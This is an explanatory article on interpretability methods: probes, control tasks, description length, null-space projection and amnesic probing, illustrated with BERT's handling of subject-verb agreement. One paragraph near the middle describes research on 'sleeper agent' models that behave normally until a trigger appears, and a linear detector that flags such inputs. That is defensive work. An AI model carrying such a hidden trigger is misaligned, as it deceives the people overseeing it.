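# How researchers decide what internal structures in neural networks represent

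## What it means to say that a network represents something

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Engineers design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns, and the result is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Researchers often report finding a structure in these numbers that represents something, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the position of the pieces in a board game, or the truth of a sentence. Such a report may be correct, or it may describe information that the network never uses or a pattern that the researchers' own method created.

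*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the sentence "The man with the children … at us", with the verb left out, as a test case for BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The subject, "man", is singular and requires "waves", while the nearer noun, "children", is plural and would go with "wave". Suppose BERT gives "waves" the higher probability. It may do so because some internal structure represents the subject's number. But it may instead have learned that "man" and "waves" often occur together in its training text, so the correct answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

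### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT and 512 in Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research.

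BERT and Pythia are both transformers, the design behind most current language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties of transformers that make them easier to study. First, each layer adds its results to the list it received, so information from early layers can persist to the end. Second, information passes from one token to another only through components called attention heads. If the grammatical number of "man" affects the verb four words later, some attention head must have carried that information there.

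One can picture an activation of 768 numbers as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction φ, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

φ · h = φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … + φ₇₆₈h₇₆₈

In two dimensions, the activation (2, 1) has a value of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If plural subjects always gave high values along some direction and singular subjects gave low ones, that direction would encode grammatical number. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode properties in this way. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation in some settings but list many counterexamples.

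Researchers turned to directions because single entries of an activation, often called neurons, proved hard to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

Researchers often use three tools in this work. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs to see how the output changes. Activation patching is an intervention in which the new values come from the same network's run on a different input. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov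 trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 such units for Pythia's 512-number activations. Typically, only a few dozen units are active at once.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used probes to find a handful of directions in BERT that separate singular from plural subjects. They then moved activations to the opposite side, as if the subject had the other number. Making this change at the eighth layer reduced BERT's accuracy at conjugating verbs from 91.7% to 15.4%. Changing only the activation at the subject's position in that layer reduced accuracy only to 57.5%. By that depth the encoding had spread to other words, at least in sentences with a second cue to the subject's number. In the last layers, only the position of the missing verb mattered.

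This is unusually strong evidence, though Hao and Linzen's sentences all followed one template, and they warn that other factors may matter in ordinary text. Later work has moved to larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a subject-verb agreement experiment on six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each of the 1,200 prompts includes a distracting noun that is plural when the subject is singular and singular when the subject is plural.

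### Representation, vehicle and content

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that this loose sense of the word lets engineers compare and manipulate internal states without settling what those states are about. But in this sense, BERT has a representation of "man" as soon as it has processed the word, so researchers have nothing further to test.

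In the strict sense, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and whose role in the system is to supply that information. Harding ties this sense to explanation, so saying that BERT represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural implies that BERT would have failed at the task if it hadn't. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people who use the term loosely call activations representations because they presume that activations play the role the strict sense requires.

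Nobody designed the individual parts of a trained network, so it may seem odd to say that they have roles. Philosophers met the same difficulty with brains. According to one influential group of theories, a brain state has the role that the organism's ancestors evolved to use it for. Networks have no such ancestry, but Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning can also give a state a role if the state reliably contributes to success. On this account, training would give the parts of a network their roles. Harding notes that the account fits language models imperfectly, because they often perform tasks that nobody explicitly trained them to do.

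The vehicle of a representation is the internal structure that does the representing, and the content is what it stands for. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the agreement example, the directions that Hao and Linzen found are a candidate vehicle, and the proposed content is "the subject is singular" or "the subject is plural". Harding argues that the natural vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs, because a single activation is only a list of numbers and is informative only by contrast with the activations that other inputs would have produced.

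Researchers can agree on the vehicle and still disagree about the content. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, recounts a long dispute over a region of the human brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Its discoverers named it the fusiform face area, but others found that it also became active when bird-watchers looked at birds and car experts looked at cars. They proposed that it deals with whatever a person is expert at telling apart. The agreement example raises a similar, smaller puzzle. In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that units marking the plural had a strong effect on the verb, while units marking the singular had a weaker one. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. If so, it is slightly wrong to say that these units represent number.

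Researchers have for years used the word "feature" both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that networks "consist of" features, which makes features parts of the network, but also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the pictured dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but also for directions in activation space. Using one word for both obscures the fact that researchers have to find out both what a network represents and which of its parts represent it.

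A newer definition, from a survey by Barez and colleagues, describes a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Researchers also call the units of a sparse autoencoder features, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of these units may be non-causal or illusory. Calling such a unit a feature in the survey's sense assumes the result of a test that researchers may not have run. It is safer to use "feature" for the unit, whatever it does, and "property" for what the unit supposedly stands for.

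### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria.

- **Information:** the pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

The first two follow from the strict sense of the word. Misrepresentation is less obvious, and Harding includes it because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In one of her invented cases, BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent a word incorrectly.

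A network misrepresents a property when its activations generally carry information about that property but are wrong in a particular case. For example, BERT's activations may generally carry information about whether a subject is singular or plural, but encode the subject "man" as plural in one sentence. The later layers then use that information, and the model produces "wave" instead of "waves". Changing only that state to singular should correct the verb. If the activations carried no information about grammatical number, they would not represent it at all, correctly or incorrectly.

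Harding calls the criteria building blocks and does not offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. She draws them from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and expects rival theories to combine them differently. Each criterion needs its own kind of experiment. A probe tests for information, and different kinds of intervention test for use and for misrepresentation.

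### Four aspects and three levels

Other researchers doubt that a single standard should apply to the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how neuroscience, computer science and philosophy use the term, and separated four aspects: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later parts of the system could use, and the system may actually use it.

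These aspects do not always occur together. A rat looking for food in a maze has no use for detailed information about the texture of the walls, unless it tries to climb out. The retina carries useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process it extensively to put it in a format that a simple decoder could read.

Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to build three levels of thinking about representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This lets computer scientists study the mathematical properties of a layer without arguing over definitions, but it doesn't account for error. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup as before.

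At Level 2, the information must be useful, in a usable format, or both. The typical evidence is a successful linear probe, which shows that a simple decoder could read the property. A representation can now be wrong. For example, people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet, and if the task of the responding brain area is to find other people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the researcher has assumed what the task is, and a state that passes the test may still have no effect on anything.

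Level 3 requires that the system use the state, so it can help explain how the system actually works and which state caused a particular error. But knowing that a state has a causal effect does not settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its response to prey, and they still debate whether the state there represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later, such as a person's memory of a foreign phrase learned by sound but not yet understood.

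Baker and colleagues say their levels are "not intended to carry a value judgment", and each level suits different projects. An engineer who wants to reuse a network for a new task, for example, needs to know what information its activations make available, whether or not the original network relied on it. At a 2024 conference, the team asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The answers varied widely, but nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than they thought. Although the poll was small and informal, it suggests that some researchers have a stronger notion of representation in mind than their published experiments support.

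Harding's criteria are more demanding than Level 1 or Level 2 because they require the network to use the information. The two positions are compatible if each claim states its level. Researchers can say that an early layer of BERT represents grammatical number at Level 1, as long as they don't cite this as the reason the model wrote "waves".

### Representation, mechanism or artefact

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in BERT that separates singular from plural subjects. The direction is a representation if it carries the subject's number and has the role of supplying it to later processing. It belongs to a mechanism if it is one of the organised parts and causal steps that lead from the subject "man" to the verb "waves". The finding is an artefact if the method, the data or chance produced it and it does not correspond to anything the network computes. For example, if the plural sentences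 in the data were also longer, a probe might have learned to detect length.

Evidence that a network's activations contain some information does not automatically show that the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count up to ten simple shapes. In the final layers, probes could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the activations of patches containing shapes. Yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different total did not change the answer, so the network was no longer using the information in them.

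The middle layers showed the reverse. Probes recovered the total poorly from these patches, but transplanting one patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from one to two. With three or four shapes, the same procedure often moved the answer towards the right total without reaching it. The patches are clearly part of the mechanism, but what they represent remains uncertain. A weak probe result does not prove that the total is absent, since it might be present in a format that a linear probe cannot read.

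Even a successful intervention can mislead, because it shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of phrases such as "The dogs that the woman sees". It seemed to help the verb agree with the main subject, "dogs". But when they recorded the feature's values without intervening, they found that these followed whether the other noun, "woman", was singular or plural. Pythia did not use the feature for agreement with the main subject in these sentences.

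Most findings only partly reflect information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined which sparse-autoencoder features a probe relied on to separate true from false statements in a Gemma model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The probe had therefore found something the model uses, along with a good deal that it hardly uses.

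Chance can also produce what looks like a general finding about representation. Huh and colleagues (2024) observed that larger models arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways, and proposed that all of them are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that a similar arrangement does not determine what any of the activations stand for. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this growth, many of the similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore be due to chance.

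## Information: whether a property can be read from the activations

Researchers usually test Harding's first criterion, that activations bear information about a property, with a probe. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when a series of studies recounted by Barez and colleagues asked whether a simple classifier could extract properties such as part of speech and sentence length from a language model's layers.

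### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know if BERT's eighth layer carries information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She collects sentences and labels each subject singular or plural. She runs every sentence through BERT and records the eighth layer's activation at a chosen position, such as that of the missing verb. BERT's weights stay fixed. She now has a list of pairs, each made up of an activation (768 numbers) and a label.

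Next she sets some of the pairs aside as a test set and trains the probe on the rest. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies the activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the resulting score into a probability:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A linear probe's weights define a direction, so training the probe means searching for a direction that separates plural from singular subjects. A non-linear probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the activation and the answer.

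Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a single sentence, the loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, the loss is 1 bit. A probability of 0.87 gives a loss of about 0.2 bits, and a probability of 0.01, which means the probe was confident in the wrong label, gives a loss of more than 6 bits.

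Finally, the researcher averages the loss over the test set, which was not used to train the probe. Harding counts a probe as successful if this average is below a chosen threshold. By her definition, activations bear information about a property if researchers can find a successful probe for it.

### From the loss to the information

This definition rests on a quantity from information theory, the mutual information between the label Z and the activation h:

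I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the label Z, which measures the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation h. H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing h. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(Z) is 1 bit. If 90% are singular, H(Z) is about 0.47 bits, and a probe that always predicts "singular" will be right 90% of the time without using the activations.

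The difficulty is H(Z|h), which depends on the true probability of each label given each activation. Nobody knows these probabilities, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) calls the mutual information intractable for this reason. But a probe's loss puts a limit on it, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the probe's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

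loss = H(Z|h) + average of D(p‖q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than H(Z|h). It follows that

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If the labels are balanced and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They may carry more. If they leave only 0.05 bits of uncertainty, they carry 0.95 bits, and the other 0.15 bits of loss come from the probe's imperfection.

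A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information the activations carry about a property. If the property has 1 bit of entropy, a probe with a loss of 0.9 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.1 bits, but a better probe might show that they carry at least 0.8. Researchers estimate the loss from a limited number of test sentences, so the bound is itself an estimate.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Most researchers at the time preferred simple probes because they feared that a complex one would learn the task by itself.

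### Why almost any network passes

The same paper contains a short proof that suggests the information criterion rules out almost nothing. Processing can destroy information but never add any, so BERT's activations cannot carry more information about grammar than the sentence itself. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they cannot carry less information either. This holds for every layer that keeps its inputs distinct.

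The assumption is a mild one. Even if a network assigned each word in each sentence a random point in a continuous space, the probability that two of the points would coincide is zero. (The proof ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers.)

The argument also applies to untrained networks. If a copy of BERT with random weights keeps its inputs distinct, its activations contain all the information about a sentence that the trained BERT's do, including the number of its subject and whether it has a prime number of letters. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result on both networks. Researchers would learn something about English, such as how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, but nothing about BERT.

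Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's activations and to 0.39 with fastText. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested, and in Turkish it left 0.13 bits more uncertainty than fastText. That should be impossible, since BERT's activations are enough to identify the word and hence its fastText numbers, so the probe, being imperfect, must have failed to extract information that was there.

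Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they offered no measure of ease. Two other papers from the same period proposed ways to account for the probe's contribution.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success is due to memorising. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", every occurrence of "dog" counted as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label.

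The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a similar probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

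Selectivity also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Training therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but the probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied largely on recognising individual words, and that this was harder to do in the trained layer, so the probe's success there must have come from something ELMo had learned.

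Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also pointed out that control tasks remove ambiguity, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, always gets the same label.

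In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. This doubt seems right, because a probe can memorise labels for words more easily if the activations make the words easy to tell apart. Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, and a single score does not separate their effects.

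### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured ease of extraction more directly. They imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, but Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe.

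One way to include this cost is to send the labels in portions. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ items in the first portion, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(next portion | activations, probe trained on earlier portions)

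If the activations are clearly organised by part of speech, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the rest of the message is short. If the labels are arbitrary, the probe must keep memorising new words and the message stays long.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. At the lowest layer, where each word has the same list of numbers in every context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Yet the description length, the amount of data needed to send the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. At the next layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across probe designs. Of ten designs tested at the lowest layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter description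 length for the real ones.

The method also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. A probe identified the type of phrase, such as a noun phrase, with 86.4% accuracy from the trained ELMo and 77.6% from a version with random weights above the lowest layer. Sending the labels took 570 kilobits with the trained network and 1,081 with the random one. Description length therefore reflects a difference that mutual information cannot, according to the proof by Pimentel and colleagues.

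### Properties the network never needed

A property may be easy to extract even if it played no part in what the network learned to do. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group of networks only on examples in which every sentence had a singular subject, so the subject's grammatical number could not help with the task.

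Probes still recovered grammatical number with 76–80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary text scored 77–82%. The probes could not have relied on memorising which nouns are plural, because no word that indicated number appeared in both the probes' training and test sets.

Part of the explanation was that the networks started with word vectors from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 67–71%. This was still above chance, and almost the same whether or not the training sentences varied in grammatical number.

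They then built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still predict, well above chance, whether a string contained a "c". Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

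All these networks were small and of types that transformers have since replaced. But the lesson does not depend on their size, and it agrees with Huang and Chang's finding that a vision transformer's last layers hold a readable count that no longer affects its answer. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that researchers may learn more from a failed probe than from a successful one. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, and say it is improper to infer from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. Failure is stronger evidence of absence when several kinds of probe have failed.

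### What researchers kept

By 2026, researchers still used the controls from this period but had largely given up the idea that a good probe score explains behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report a control task, use the simplest adequate probe, show the trend across layers as well as the best score, and check that results survive a change of random seed or data. A claim that the network uses the property also needs an intervention. They treat probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. Pimentel and colleagues advised using the strongest possible probe, but this has not become standard because most researchers no longer consider the amount of information the interesting quantity.

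Some studies use Hewitt and Liang's method almost unchanged. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigned a random part of speech to each word in its data. Others adapt the method to test for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from the written reasoning of the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes had to predict whether patching in an activation would lead to a successful answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting where in the reasoning an activation came from.

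To rule out that the probes detected only position, the study shuffled the success and failure labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes had therefore detected something about the activations besides their position.

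For some purposes, researchers only need to know that a property can be read from the activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. A linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector can flag triggered inputs whether or not the direction it reads helps cause the behaviour.

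### Linear decodability as a usable format

Another reason to prefer linear probes is that they compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which is typically also the first step a unit in the next layer performs. If a linear probe can read the subject's number, a single later unit could also read it in one step, so the probe's success is evidence that the information is in a usable format. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists often call information that can be read this way "explicit".

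A linear probe can miss information that is present in the activations. Suppose an activation encodes the grammatical number of one noun along one direction and that of another noun along a second direction, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and a researcher wants to know whether the two nouns have the same number. They do at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the first pair of points from the second. If all four points are equally common, the best linear probe has a loss of 1 bit, the same as guessing, and so shows no information, while a probe with a hidden layer can answer perfectly.

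The non-linear probe's success is ambiguous. The network may have encoded the agreement between the nouns in a complicated form, or it may have encoded only each noun's number, with the probe computing the comparison. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is encoded in the activations and one that is only computable from them. Using only linear probes avoids many such cases, but it assumes that the network itself reads its activations linearly.

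Baker and colleagues give reasons to doubt that assumption for brains, and similar reasons apply to artificial networks. The assumption may be too strict, because single neurons can perform non-linear operations. Similarly, the many layers of a transformer after the one under study can together compute the comparison that the linear probe missed. The assumption may also be too lenient, because a linear probe can combine all the entries of an activation in any proportions, while a real neuron typically connects to only a small share of the others and may be unable to read the direction the probe found.

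Whether a format is usable depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for someone with the key. Harding accepts this and treats probes as proxies for how the later layers could read the information. If those layers were linear, the probes should be linear too. Otherwise, the test should include some non-linear probes. She leaves open exactly which probes qualify for a given network.

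Harding also separates this role from another, in which probes help researchers decide where to look. If a weak linear probe succeeds only in a few middle layers, those layers are good candidates for an intervention, whether or not the network reads them linearly. The result helps researchers choose the next experiment but does not yet support a claim about format.

### Representational bias

Even when a network uses two properties equally, one may stand out much more in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained networks to compute several properties of the same input, so they knew in advance what information the activations had to contain. Simple properties accounted for more of the variation in the activations than complex ones, even when the network computed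 both equally well. Properties the network learned earlier also accounted for more of the variation than those it learned later.

Suppose a simple property moves an activation by 3 units either way along one direction, and a complex property moves it by 0.3 units either way along another. Variance grows with the square of the distance, so the simple property accounts for 9 / (9 + 0.09), or about 99%, of their combined variance. A linear probe trained with the right labels could still read either property. But many other methods find the largest sources of variation, or compare two systems by how far apart each one places the same inputs. These methods would detect the simple property and almost entirely miss the complex one.

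The bias can also mislead researchers who compare whole networks. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on both an easy and a hard task look very similar to networks trained on the easy task alone. The similarity reflects the easy computation they share, but it hides the fact that only the first group can do the hard task. The 2024 paper suggests that if brains also favour simple properties, a model could account for most of the variance in brain activity and still miss the most complex and interesting signals.

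Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easily found linear properties play an important causal role in what the network does. But they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which the whole field studies the properties that produce strong signals and neglects others that matter just as much. Probing only partly protects against this, because a researcher must already suspect that a property is there before she can label examples of it.

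## Use: whether the network relies on the information

Harding's second criterion is that the network uses the information its activations carry. She tests this with a counterfactual. If BERT uses the information that "man" is singular, removing that information and leaving everything else unchanged should make BERT worse at choosing "waves" over "wave". The intervention may remove too little or too much, which would make the result unreliable.

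### The ablate and control conditions

Nobody can check directly that an intervention has hidden grammatical number from BERT's later layers, so Harding again lets probes stand in for them. An intervention a, which replaces the activation h with a(h), meets the ablate condition if every successful and plausible probe g for number becomes less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is the entropy of the probe's prediction for this one sentence. If a probe gives a 98% probability that the subject of "The man with the children … at us" is singular, H is 0.14 bits. If the probability falls to 60% after the intervention, H rises to 0.97 bits. The condition has to hold for every plausible probe, because if one of them can still predict the subject's number with high probability, the later layers may be able to as well. BERT would then still predict "waves", and the researcher would wrongly conclude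 that it doesn't use the information.

The control condition guards against the opposite mistake. BERT's activation may also carry the structure of the sentence, including the fact that "man" and not "children" is the subject. Harding imagines an intervention on number that leaves BERT undecided between "waves" and "wave", exactly as the researcher predicted, but that has also scrambled the sentence structure. BERT may have failed because it lost track of which noun was the subject. To exclude this, the predictions of every plausible probe for any other property Y should stay almost the same:

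D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. If a probe for structure gives "man" a 95% probability of being the subject before the intervention and 94% after it, the divergence is about 0.001 bits. If the probability drops to 50%, the divergence is about 0.7 bits and the intervention fails the condition.

Harding adds that performance must fall "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about grammatical number should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the intervention, it is doing worse at the task but still treats the subject as singular, so the intervention has probably damaged information about tense.

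No experiment can fully meet these conditions, since researchers cannot train every plausible probe or list every other property. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. Researchers can train several probes for each property and treat them as a sample. They can control for the properties in rival explanations, and compare an intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties occurred together throughout training and no intervention can separate them, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

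### Iterative null-space projection

A common way to remove a property is iterative null-space projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a property with two labels, researchers train a linear probe, scale its weights w to length 1, and flatten every activation along that direction:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Once researchers remove the direction a probe uses from the activations, the probe gives every sentence the same score. A new probe trained on the altered activations may find another useful direction, so the researchers remove that one too. They continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

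INLP meets the ablate condition only if the later layers read the property linearly. Harding notes that Ravfogel and colleagues could still train a non-linear probe to predict the property after applying INLP. Her more serious objection is that the method does nothing to protect other properties. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with grammatical number along (1, 0) and sentence structure along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) has a value of 2 along both directions. Removing the number direction turns it into (0, 1), which reduces the value for number to 0 but also reduces the value for structure to 0.8. If BERT then picks the wrong verb, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the loss of number or the damage to structure caused the error.

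This happens whenever two directions are not at right angles, which is unavoidable for some pairs if there are more properties than dimensions. INLP also leaves probes with no information at all, while the ablate condition requires only that they become less certain. Harding suggests a gentler method that changes the activation in small steps until the number probe is unsure, while penalizing any change in the other probes' predictions. She still accepts INLP as a source of coarse evidence.

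### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT relies on the information that probes can extract from it. They removed one linguistic property at a time from the final layer's activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for hidden words, which BERT predicts from the context. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 57.0% on the data for the first three properties and 57.7% on the data for the others.

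| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 71.2% (11.4%) | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 78.3% (13.2%) | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% (86.1%) | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
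| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% (58.5%) | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase about as well as the twelve parts of speech. Yet removing the parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 percentage points, while removing phrase starts lowered it by less than one. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries slightly raised its accuracy. In that setting, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between how well a probe could identify a property and how much BERT relied on it, although six properties are few for such a comparison. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last.

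The random baseline matters most in the first row. INLP removed so many directions that it erased the entire 768-number activation, and removing random directions did the same damage. By the study's own standard, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to guess hidden words.

The evidence for part of speech is much better, because BERT made the expected kind of errors. After part-of-speech information was removed, its accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while random removal had no such effect. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 of them afterward.

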